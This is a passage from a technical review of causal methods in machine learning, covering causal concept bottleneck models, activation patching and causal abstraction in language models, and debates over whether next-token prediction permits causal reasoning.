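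### Accuracy with a right graph and a wrong one

The five models contain no images, so the researchers made artificial inputs. They compressed each case's true values into a vector and mixed it half and half with random noise. The table shows the percentage of cases in which different networks predicted one chosen variable correctly. For the last column, the researchers altered all of the arrows at random by reversing, adding or removing them.

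| Model | Ordinary network | Flat bottleneck | Causal bottleneck | Causal bottleneck, corrupted graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 71.0 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 70.2 |
| Sachs | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| Insurance | 66.8 | 67.1 | 66.4 | 67.2 |
| Alarm | 62.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 61.4 |
| Hailfinder | 72.0 | 72.2 | 74.1 | 72.4 |

Most of these figures have an uncertainty of one to three points, so the differences are mostly noise. Building in a causal graph reduces accuracy little or not at all here. Results on real images were also close to those of an ordinary network, with 80.5 against 80.0 per cent on the chest x-rays and 58.1 against 60.3 per cent on a set of bird photographs.

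The last column is the most important. De Felice and colleagues regard it as evidence of robustness, which it is for prediction, but it also means that users can't judge from accuracy whether the graph is right. They also prove that the design can approximate any function of the input whatever its graph, because the weights depend on the input and a suitable weight on any parent can give the correct prediction.

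One of their own examples shows how this affects the explanations. The network gives an Asia patient a 99 per cent probability of lung cancer and predicts that the patient is not short of breath. The weight on bronchitis pushes the prediction towards breathlessness, but a stronger negative weight on "tuberculosis or lung cancer" outweighs it. Read literally, the equation implies that curing the cancer would make this patient more likely to be short of breath. In Asia, as in real life, lung disease makes breathlessness more likely. The arrow is correct and the prediction may well be too, but the weight is not a plausible account of how the disease works. De Felice and colleagues claim that the network's approximation is good enough for reliable interventions, though they don't claim to identify the true functions. This example makes even that claim hard to accept without further tests.

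*Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warned that malicious actors might use a wrong graph to conceal an algorithm's biases. For instance, a bank could draw a graph with no arrow from an applicant's postcode to the decision. Every explanation would then leave out postcodes, even if the encoder had inferred the postcode from the rest of the application, and the network's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

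### Concept leakage

The bank example depends on information that travels through the network without appearing in the graph. In concept leakage, the numbers meant to represent a concept also carry other information, and the network uses it. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage by comparing a network's accuracy with that of the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts. Any accuracy beyond that predictor's must come from other information. They note that other researchers consider leakage inherent in designs that represent concepts by long vectors, and they include causally reliable concept bottleneck models among those designs.

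An experiment by De Felice and colleagues lets us estimate the amount. They removed every variable from Asia except smoking and breathlessness. By Asia's published probabilities, always answering "no" for breathlessness is right about 56 per cent of the time, and the best prediction from smoking alone is right about 62 per cent of the time. The causal bottleneck reached 70.8 per cent, nearly the same as an ordinary network with no bottleneck. So about nine points of its fifteen-point gain over always answering "no" came from information other than smoking, the only named concept.

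The researchers present this as a strength because the network stays accurate even when the list of concepts is incomplete. Kalampalikis and colleagues would call it a side channel, which they don't count as leakage if it is deliberate. But a user who looks at the graph sees a single arrow from smoking to breathlessness, with no sign that most of the predictive power comes from elsewhere.

Kalampalikis and colleagues propose making the side channel separate and visible. Experts specify which concepts may influence each other and the label, and the network connects them only along those routes. If the optional side channel is included, training discourages the network from relying on it, and the researchers measure how much the predictions still depend on it. They use causality only as a guiding analogy, so an arrow in their graph need not stand for a cause.

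### Correcting a concept

A causal graph should be most useful when a user changes a concept's value. De Felice and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values, starting at the top of the graph, and measured accuracy on the variables further down. Accuracy improved more in their design than in the flat ones after the same number of corrections. When a user corrects "smoker", their model also updates its predictions for bronchitis and lung cancer.

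The choice of measure favours the causal design, since concepts in a flat list can't affect one another. For the final prediction alone, the researchers found that correcting single concepts helped all the designs by similar amounts. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, later ran their own comparison, which included the causally reliable design. On Asia and Sachs, corrections helped all the networks they tested about equally.

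Treating a correction as an intervention is also debatable. Suppose a doctor finds that a patient has lung cancer which the network had missed. This is evidence that the patient smokes, so the network should also raise its estimate of smoking. If an experiment could give someone lung cancer, the cancer would reveal nothing about whether that person smokes. A causal graph in which setting a variable cuts the arrows into it treats both cases like the experiment and leaves the estimate of smoking unchanged, which is wrong when correcting a mistake. Correcting causes before their effects, as in these experiments, largely hides the difference, but a doctor who corrected the lung cancer first would notice it.

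In another experiment, networks had to tell odd from even in images of coloured handwritten digits. All odd digits were green in the training images, and all even digits were green in the test images. The discovery algorithm found a link between colour and parity, which the language model correctly deleted. Before any corrections, the network built on the resulting graph failed like all the others. The graph kept colour out of the step from digit to parity, but the encoder had still learned to use colour to identify the digit. Once the researchers supplied the true digit, the network classified about 90 per cent of the images correctly, far more than the others.

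### Graphs of the network's own reasoning

De Felice and colleagues want their graph to match causes and effects in the world. A graph can instead describe how a network infers one concept from another, whether or not the world works that way. For example, a network might infer smoking from lung cancer and then predict a heart attack from smoking. An accurate graph of its reasoning would have an arrow from lung cancer to smoking, even though smoking causes lung cancer.

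An early attempt to draw such graphs, *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024), was applied post-hoc to a finished black box. It used a form of distillation, in which a second network learned to imitate the black box's scores. The second network also predicted named concepts and connected them in a causal graph. A causal discovery algorithm produced the graph, though experts could also have supplied it.

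This approach is attractive because it leaves the black box unchanged. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a fraud detection company, where a small loss of accuracy can be expensive. With the false alarm rate fixed at 5 per cent, their black box caught 63 per cent of fraudulent transactions, compared with 47 per cent for a concept bottleneck model. The best versions of the imitation reached about 99 per cent on a scale where 100 per cent means scores identical to the black box's.

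Those versions, however, received the black box's score as an input. Without it, agreement with the black box was 96.6 per cent on fraud and 94.3 per cent on a bird recognition task, about the same as for a flat bottleneck trained to imitate the same black box. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the extra input explains the difference. Even perfect agreement would not show that the black box reaches its scores through the causal steps in the graph. The same doubt applies to attempts to fit causal graphs to language models that have already been trained.

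*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) avoids the doubt about imitation by making the graph part of the predictor and learning it during training. The network keeps two copies of every concept, one to explain other concepts and one to be explained by them, and a table of adjustable weights connects the copies. Training removes weak connections and penalises loops. When the network is in use, the two copies merge into ordinary chains of causes and effects.

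The network lost little accuracy. Averaged over all labels, it was right 78.2 per cent of the time on the CelebA photographs, against 79.0 for a plain concept bottleneck model and 79.6 for a black box. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it scored 93.3 per cent, between the plain bottleneck's 92.2 and the black box's 94.9. After seven corrections on CelebA, its accuracy on the remaining labels had risen by about 15 percentage points. The flat designs improved that much only after users had corrected every concept.

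The learned graphs clearly don't describe real causal relationships. In one, the network uses a person's attractiveness to predict that they are wearing lipstick. In a separate example, the researchers set "wearing lipstick" to "yes", which changed "attractive". When they added make-up, the network predicted that the person had big lips. A graph without loops can't contain both an arrow from attractiveness to lipstick and an effect of lipstick on attractiveness, so the examples probably come from different training runs. If so, the same data can lead to quite different graphs.

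Dominici and colleagues recommend their graphs for checking and controlling a network, not for learning about the data. They argue, for example, that if no path leads from one variable to another, the second provably doesn't depend on the first. They also blocked all the paths between two related variables by fixing the variables in between, and the remaining effect of one on the other was exactly zero on all four datasets. In flat designs, nearly all of the effect remained.

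The zero follows from the design, because fixing every variable on the way leaves no route through the graph. This guarantee is useful to someone who changes a concept inside the network, but the prediction may still depend on what the concept stands for. The network also bases each prediction on a vector computed directly from the image. If that vector contains information about gender, a person's visible gender can affect the prediction even though the graph has no path from "gender". An auditor checking for discrimination would still need to test the network on different photographs.

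### Exact interventions in a circuit

The designs above learn to approximate the effects of an intervention, while Chen and Zhao compute them exactly in one part of their network. This part is a probabilistic circuit, whose units only add and multiply probabilities. They build it from a causal graph and estimate its probabilities from data. To set a variable, they remove the factors that made it depend on its causes, keep only the chosen value, and run the circuit once. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, which can become enormous for a complicated graph.

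The circuit knows what usually happens when someone smokes, but it hasn't seen the patient. A separate neural network reads the input and estimates the concepts, which Chen and Zhao call attributes. It has the opposite weakness, since changing one of its estimates doesn't affect the others. An exact combination would require knowing how the input itself would have changed under the intervention. Chen and Zhao point out that we generally don't know this. (The same gap prevents black-box predictors from being causally interpretable.) They therefore use a compromise:

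P(a | x) ∝ P_network(a | x)^(1−α) × P_circuit(a)^α

Here a stands for the values of the attributes, both probabilities already take the intervention into account, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the circuit gets. In an invented example, the network gives a patient a 10 per cent chance of bronchitis, and the circuit gives 60 per cent to people who have been made to smoke. The combined estimate is 29 per cent with α = 0.5 and 54 per cent with α = 0.9. The calculation inside the circuit is exact, but the answer for this patient depends on the value someone chooses for α.

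Under ordinary conditions, Chen and Zhao's method was clearly better than the others on only one of four datasets, in which the task was to add two handwritten digits. Its advantage was much larger when the neural network could no longer read the images properly. Turning the digit images upside down reduced accuracy on individual digits from over 92 per cent to below 20 per cent. After one correction, the method beat the next best by 23 percentage points. On upside-down faces, it led by 24 points after two corrections.

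In those tests the researchers set α to 0.9, so the predictions relied mainly on the graph. The graphs were also unusually trustworthy, because Chen and Zhao had generated the digit pairs from their own causal model and had drawn the graph for the faces by hand over just five attributes. The experiments show that a good graph helps when perception fails, but not what happens when the graph is wrong. Relying on it so heavily would then presumably do harm.

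### Language models that generate text

All these networks are classifiers. The largest of their graphs, for the bird photographs, has a little over a hundred variables. It is unclear whether anyone has built a text generator whose concepts are connected by a causal graph. The language model Steerling has over a hundred thousand concepts, but no arrows connect them.

Adding the arrows would be difficult with present methods. A hundred thousand concepts form about five billion pairs. De Felice and colleagues asked a language model about all 666 pairs in Alarm, with background text for each, and stopped the experiment after 24 hours. Discovery algorithms reduce the number of questions, but they also become slow. Dominici and colleagues couldn't run theirs on the CIFAR-10 concepts because it would have taken too much computation.

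The meaning of the arrows is also less obvious in a language model. The concepts in an x-ray all describe one patient, and medicine gives some idea of how they affect each other. A language model might write a medical report and then a fairy tale in which a kiss cures a coma, and no single graph of the world fits both. A graph of the model's own reasoning could fit both, but it would have to show how concepts in one sentence influence those in the next, and none of the designs above handles sequences.

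## Interventions inside networks that are already trained

Building causal structure into networks may be unnecessary, because a trained network is already a causal system with known functions. Its owner can experiment on it at will. An engineer can run a network on the same input with and without an intervention in a fraction of a second, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient over the same week both with and without a drug. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger (2024) contrasts work on networks with research on the brain and the weather, where even basic experiments are expensive, and calls it an "ideal sort of neuroscientist situation".

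The approach also works on the language models people already use, and it costs nothing in accuracy.

Knowing all of a network's arithmetic doesn't answer the questions people ask about it. As a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab points out, one can follow every operation without learning whether the network treats all groups fairly. To answer such questions, researchers first have to work out which internal values correspond to which concepts, if any do.

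### Activation patching

An activation is a value that a network computes on the way from its input to its output. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, use it to study gender bias. One of their prompts is "The technician told the customer that she". The model might continue with "had completed the repair", which makes the technician a woman, or with "could pay with cash", which makes the customer one. The experiment goes as follows:

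1. Run the model on the prompt and record the probabilities of the two continuations.
2. Run it on the same prompt with "he" in place of "she", and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the activation of one chosen component with the saved one. Everything later in the network computes as usual from the altered value.
4. Compare the new probabilities with those from the first run.

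To measure the effect, Yan and colleagues divide the probability of the repair continuation by that of the cash continuation and calculate the proportional change in this ratio. In an invented example, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.06 in the first run and 0.03 each after the patch. The ratio triples from 1/3 to 1, so the effect is 3 − 1 = 2. An effect of 0 would mean the component made no difference. Changing only the prompt would show that the pronoun matters, but not which parts of the network are involved.

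Testing one component at a time can be misleading. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, Yan and colleagues found that patching two components together sometimes had a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. But there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in that family, has 1,200 attention heads (units that each perform their own attention operation), which form about 720,000 pairs and 287 million triples. The researchers therefore used a search that patches components partially and adjusts the amounts gradually. On a mid-sized GPT-2, this was 229 times faster than repeatedly adding the best single component, and nearly as effective.

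### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

Patching shows that a component matters but not what it computes. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with a simple causal model that a person can understand. The simple model describes the network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results.

The Stanford post uses a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

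S ← x₁ + x₂, W ← x₃, Y ← S + W

For the input [1, 3, 5], this model gives S = 4, W = 5 and Y = 9. For [4, 5, 6], it gives S = 9 and Y = 15. If we run the model on [1, 3, 5] but set S to 9, its value in the second run, the output is 9 + 5 = 14.

Suppose we suspect that a particular neuron plays the role of S. We run the network on both inputs, copy that neuron's activation from the second run into the first, and look at the output. If it is 14, that is evidence for the hypothesis. If the network instead added the last two numbers first, swapping its partial sum would replace 3 + 5 = 8 with 5 + 6 = 11, and the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. The swap can therefore distinguish the two procedures, which ordinary tests can't do because both add correctly.

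A single match could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. A network can answer every input correctly when nothing is swapped and still score badly on this measure.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as

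τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simple model, and i is an intervention on the network. The mapping ω turns i into the corresponding intervention on the simple model, and τ translates the network's internal state into values of the simple model's variables. The equation means that we should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or intervene on the simple model directly. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. Researchers usually also require each variable to have a separate part of the network.

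In trained networks, information about one variable tends to be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore leaves the network unchanged and trains a mapping from a layer's activations to new coordinates. The mapping is usually a rotation, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neuron activations. The researcher swaps one of these coordinates and converts the result back into activations.

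Geiger and colleagues studied a network that sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no if only one pair matches. An obvious procedure is to judge each pair separately and then compare the two judgements. The researchers found no sets of neurons that fitted this procedure, but the network did fit it after they rotated its activations. Similar interventions can overwrite a causal model that researchers have decoded from a small transformer.

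### What each kind of evidence supports

Researchers often describe these experiments as showing more than they do. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's three levels to claims about what happens inside language models. Its main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

| Evidence | Question | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do some activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
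| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will work against new tricks |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model obeyed, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this case | The same change would work on other requests |

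One example uses the prompt "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", which a model should complete with "John". We run the model again with the names swapped, then copy the activation of one attention head from that run into the original run. If the answer shifts towards "Mary", the head contributes to the answer on prompts like these. Other heads might have the same effect, so this doesn't show that the head is the only mechanism.

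Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions. Copying a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the answer depends on it. Even the second test can miss an important component, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the damage.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a fixed set of numbers to a layer's activations, for example to make it more polite or more likely to refuse. If this works, they have found a way to control the behaviour. But the same numbers may also affect other concepts, or change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. So making a model more honest by steering it is not enough to show that it has an internal variable for honesty.

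This helps explain why many findings fail to generalise. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and readouts that stop working on new kinds of text. Sometimes the evidence comes from a lower level than the claim, as when researchers infer from a correlation that they can control something. Other times the evidence is of the right kind, but several explanations fit it equally well and lead to different predictions about new prompts.

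Joshi and colleagues had a language model classify 186 claims from 50 papers to see how common such overstatement is, and seven language models then repeated the classification. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording could suggest a stronger causal conclusion than the method supports. Under a more lenient reading of conventional phrases, the figure was 47 per cent. The count measures wording but ignores hedges such as "may", and the classifiers agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the count as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. As an example of such wording, Yan and colleagues write that components with a positive effect "store stereotype information", but their experiment shows only that patching those components changes the bias.

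Joshi and colleagues may be too strict about counterfactuals. They take a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and ask what it would have output if its fifth-layer activations had been those it has for "The Colosseum is in". In their view, patching alone can't answer this, because a counterfactual also requires a structural model and an account of the unobserved factors in that run. But if the network runs deterministically, rerunning the prompt with the new activations gives the answer. The problem does arise for counterfactuals about concepts. To find out what a model would have written had it not represented a request as harmful, we must first know which activations represent harmfulness.

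### Can any network match any algorithm?

The main objection to causal abstraction also concerns the choice of mapping between activations and concepts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. No layer may lose information about the input, every layer must be able to produce every possible output, and the network must be large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.

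The result is possible because, if a layer retains the whole input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input and compute the algorithm's intermediate value from it, even if the network never computes that value. After a swap, the mapping can select whichever activations produce the output that the algorithm requires. The match then reflects the mapping's flexibility and is not evidence of how the network works.

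The researchers demonstrated the problem on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They used untrained language models with random internal numbers, which couldn't do the task. With a flexible mapping, these models matched a sensible algorithm for the task in 100 per cent of the swaps. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that such mappings are easy to find. In a simpler task, one of the three algorithms they tried never got much above chance, whichever type of mapping they used.

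Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every true statement of this kind is a good explanation. A good explanation should let us predict what the network will do in new cases. If a child uses the obvious procedure to solve the matching-pairs puzzle with shapes and faces, we expect her to solve it with arrows too. A mapping that merely stores the right swaps gives no reason to expect the network to handle new cases.

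An experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this reply. A flexible mapping had low accuracy when they tested it on names absent from its training data. But the 100 per cent result also came from new sentences, so the test cases evidently have to differ from the training cases in a relevant way.

A simpler precaution is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the same study, the accuracy of a linear mapping roughly followed the model's own ability during training, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect before the model had learned anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. They advise using linear mappings if there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the mapping in advance, so there is nothing to train. *Bucketing the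 Good Apples* (2026) instead sorts inputs by whether the match holds for them, which gives more information than a single accuracy score.

Linear mappings can also mislead, as an invented version of the adding network shows. Suppose neuron A contains the finished sum and the output copies it. Neuron B contains x₁ + x₂ but has no connection to the output. We describe the pair by two new coordinates, B and A − B. For [1, 3, 5] these are 4 and 5. If we replace the 4 with the 9 from [4, 5, 6] and convert back, A becomes 9 + 5 = 14, and so does the output. The swap gives the expected output for every pair of inputs, so the network appears to use x₁ + x₂ as an intermediate step, even though neuron B has no effect on the answer.

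Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found this kind of false match in real language models. In one experiment, they trained a linear mapping, close to a rotation, under which changing the subject's gender changed the verb from singular to plural, as in "the woman are". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. The mapping had linked a direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

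Their other main example is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Researchers had suggested that models add two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one, and the team found a mapping that seemed to isolate this step in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind often succeeded. But when the team deleted the two directions involved, accuracy on addition only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model may have compensated for the loss, but more probably it hardly uses those directions for addition. Even with a linear mapping, then, a match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a variable, and it makes sense to also test the effect of removing the supposed variable.

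### What a user learns from each approach

Suppose a bank's network turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why. If the bank built the network around a causal graph, it can immediately show her the named concepts behind the decision and how much weight each had. However, the graph may be wrong, or may not show that the network used her postcode.

With an ordinary network, the bank would need an investigator, who could patch activations between two applications that differ only in postcode to find which parts of the network transmit the difference to the decision. This could expose an influence that a built-in graph hides. However, the investigator has to suspect the postcode first and needs access to the network's internals, and the result may be a list of neurons that means little to the applicant. Patching also can't show how a higher salary would have changed the applicant's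 savings, whereas the built-in graph gives an answer, though it may be wrong.

The approaches can be combined. In interchange intervention training, which the Stanford AI Lab post describes, engineers train a network both to give the right outputs and to respond to swaps as a chosen causal model would. For the adding network, they would reward the output 14 when the 9 from [4, 5, 6] replaces the 4 from [1, 3, 5]. Engineers could also use this kind of swap to test a network with a built-in graph. If swapping the "salary" value between two applications also transferred the effect of the postcode, the "salary" label would be inaccurate.

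## Arguments that text prediction obstructs causal reasoning

Engineers can experiment on a language model as a causal system, but this doesn't show that the model can reason about causes in the world. Several researchers have argued that language models can't reason about causes because they learn by predicting text. None of their arguments rules out causal reasoning, though some identify weaknesses in models that have only learned to predict.

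### Passive data and observational data

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) argued that machine learning systems operate almost entirely at the level of seeing, so they can't answer questions about interventions they haven't encountered before, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. In Pearl's view, a system stays at this lowest level whatever property of the observed data it is trained to optimise, as long as it does so "while making no reference to the world outside the data".

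This is a fair description of a network trained on health records. In the vitamin pill example, the correlations it learns overstate the pill's effect. But text also includes reports of what people did and what happened next. If someone publishes the result of a randomised trial of the pill, a model that learns to predict the words of the report has learned the effect of an intervention without intervening itself.

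Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, conclude that passively received data need not be observational. The results of an experiment are still experimental when someone else reads about them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, give an example from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Alice reasons that she can reach the key if the cake makes her larger and creep under the door if it makes her smaller, and then she eats it and finds out what it does.

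In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl said that the restrictions no longer hold for systems trained on text, because text can contain information from the two higher levels. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the second soldier's shot would have killed him anyway. Pearl still maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model, and he expected it to need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure.

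The causal hierarchy theorem still applies to the texts themselves. A collection of newspapers is observational data about journalists, so it doesn't generally determine what a journalist would have written under a stricter editor. But the theorem doesn't prevent a reader from learning an experiment's result from an accurate report.

Reports would be of limited use if a model could only repeat them, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system can learn to experiment from recordings of someone else's experiments. Their agent, a network with a transformer as its memory, learned to imitate an expert who worked with five variables. The causal graph was different each time. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the best way to increase one of them. In every recording, variable D had no influence on variable E, even indirectly.

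The researchers then let the agent experiment on graphs in which D strongly influenced E. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched strategies based on correlations.

They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. In a text game, one property (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the player could alter objects to find out which property it was. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of the three properties. Chinchilla could solve games that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

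Both systems could experiment during the test, so these results don't show that a model can work out causes from observational data. In a follow-up test, the agent failed when it could only observe. The researchers had also selected the examples in Chinchilla's prompt for how well they worked on the two familiar properties. Still, neither system had acted during training, and both applied a causal strategy to cases that their examples didn't cover.

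### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models answer causal questions merely by repeating reports of experiments they have read. They point out that a scientist can infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, while a language model can pick up the same conclusion from Wikipedia. The model learns false statements in the same way, which would explain why its causal answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

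To make this precise, they define a meta SCM, a structural causal model whose variables contain causal facts about another SCM. In their example, a country's wealth affects both how much chocolate its people eat and how many Nobel laureates it has, but chocolate has no effect on laureates. Suppose half of all countries are wealthy. Each wealthy country has a 50% chance of high chocolate consumption and, independently, a 50% chance of many laureates, while poor countries have neither.

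A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate do. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at one quarter. The consumption figures alone don't show this, but an encyclopaedia entry that describes the causal graph does, and a text predictor can learn to connect a question about the effect of eating chocolate with that entry.

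Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant causal fact was in its training data and was the best prediction under the training objective. Proving this would require finding where the causal facts in the training data came from and showing that they were the best predictions. The researchers consider this infeasible or extremely difficult, so they only tested how often models answer correctly. In their abstract, they nevertheless state as fact that language models "cannot be causal".

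One of their experiments counts against a strict version of the conjecture. It included six questions about chains of causes with invented names, such as whether Quab causes Wahrg if Quab causes Blaong and Blaong causes Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of them right, while the newer GPT-4 got all six. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 had seen two of their other sets of questions during training, but they don't say this about the questions with invented names. Six questions are a very small test, but if GPT-4 hadn't seen them, it can't have recalled the answers from its training text, because the names are invented.

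Defenders of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 learned the general pattern from the many examples of causal chains it had read. But then "repeating causal facts" would include applying a general rule to unfamiliar cases, which is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. Like GPT-4, most people have read that mountains are cold without measuring the temperature themselves.

Similar evidence comes from outside causality. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave several models descriptions of fictional languages whose rules ran against common patterns in ordinary text. The models' answers moved in the direction the rules required and sometimes matched complex translations exactly. Merely reusing familiar patterns would often have produced the wrong output.

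The argument about parrots still points to a real weakness. Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If most web pages about the vitamin pill repeated the exaggerated benefit from the health records, a well-trained model would repeat the mistake when continuing a similar page. It might also have learned about the randomised trial, but its training would not reward it for mentioning the trial there.

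### Word order and causal order

Another argument concerns the order in which a language model processes text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*, contrast two ways to write a joint distribution, meaning the probabilities of all combinations of values. A language model goes word by word:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

In a causal graph, each variable depends only on its parents:

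P(x₁, …, x_n) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(x_n | pa_n)

Wu and colleagues conclude that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that predicting each word from earlier ones is not inherently causal, because sentences often mention an effect before its cause.

A small invented example shows what is right about this and what isn't. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days. The ground is wet on 90 per cent of rainy days and on 10 per cent of the others. If a text mentions the rain first, a model can compute the probability of rain and wet ground as

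P(rain) × P(wet | rain) = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

If the text mentions the ground first, the model needs different numbers. The ground is wet with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the probability of rain given wet ground is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The product is the same:

P(wet) × P(rain | wet) = 0.26 × 0.69 = 0.18

The other three combinations of rain and wetness also have the same probability in either order. So word order doesn't limit which joint distributions a model can represent.

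Suppose someone wets the ground with a hose. The chance of rain stays at 0.2, but a model that treated this as merely observing wet ground would put it at 0.69. The joint distribution isn't enough to determine which answer is right, because a world in which wet ground caused rain could have the same distribution. This problem would remain even if every sentence put the cause before the effect.

Wu and colleagues also discuss the sentence "Because it rained, the ground is wet, causing people to walk carefully." In their causal graph, rain affects how people walk only by wetting the ground, so once we know that the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help predict how they walk. They object that a language model takes the word "rained" into account when it predicts the end of the sentence. But a model can learn to give no weight to a word it has access to.

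Their practical findings are more persuasive. They report that the causal judgements of mainstream language models are affected by word order, irrelevant details and the distance between the two things in question. They therefore recommend using language models to guide the search for a causal graph, but not to decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points. The graph-finding procedure of De Felice and colleagues goes against this advice, since it lets a language model direct or delete links.

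Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, blames the training objective instead. The lowest average loss that a predictor can reach is the same whether a body of text is written forwards or backwards. In the rain example, it is about 1.19 bits per day whether a model predicts the rain or the ground first. Sahasrabudhe infers that the objective does not distinguish between the two directions and may therefore fail to capture the direction of causes. The paper is purely theoretical.

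The inference is doubtful, because two models can have the same loss and still learn different things. A model trained on many stories in which a glass falls and then breaks learns to predict events in that order, while one trained on the reversed stories learns the opposite order. A model can therefore learn a direction from the text even if the objective doesn't favour one.

### A model's own words as evidence

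A model that generates text faces a further problem, because it processes its own earlier words as it would anyone else's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on recordings of the expert that don't show what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize.

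Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks box 1 at random and then predicts, with complete confidence, that the prize is inside:

P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

The location of the prize is a confounder, because it affected both the expert's choice and what the expert found. The expert's choice was therefore evidence about the location. Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusion" for what happens when the model mistakenly treats its own choice as evidence too.

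Experience doesn't always correct it. In another example, the expert plays five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best but chooses it only 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose machine 1 is the best, and a model that imitates the expert picks machine 3.

If the expert had chosen machine 3, that choice would have multiplied the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to machine 1, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The model updates its odds by this factor even though it made the choice itself. If it then wins nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 3, since the best machine fails 25 per cent of the time and the others 75 per cent. Overall, the odds have doubled, so the model is more confident in machine 3 after playing it and losing than it was before.

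In one simulated run, the model chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. In another, it settled on the best machine, apparently by luck. When the researchers treated its past choices as interventions, which removes the factor of 6, the model came to favour the best machine in all three runs.

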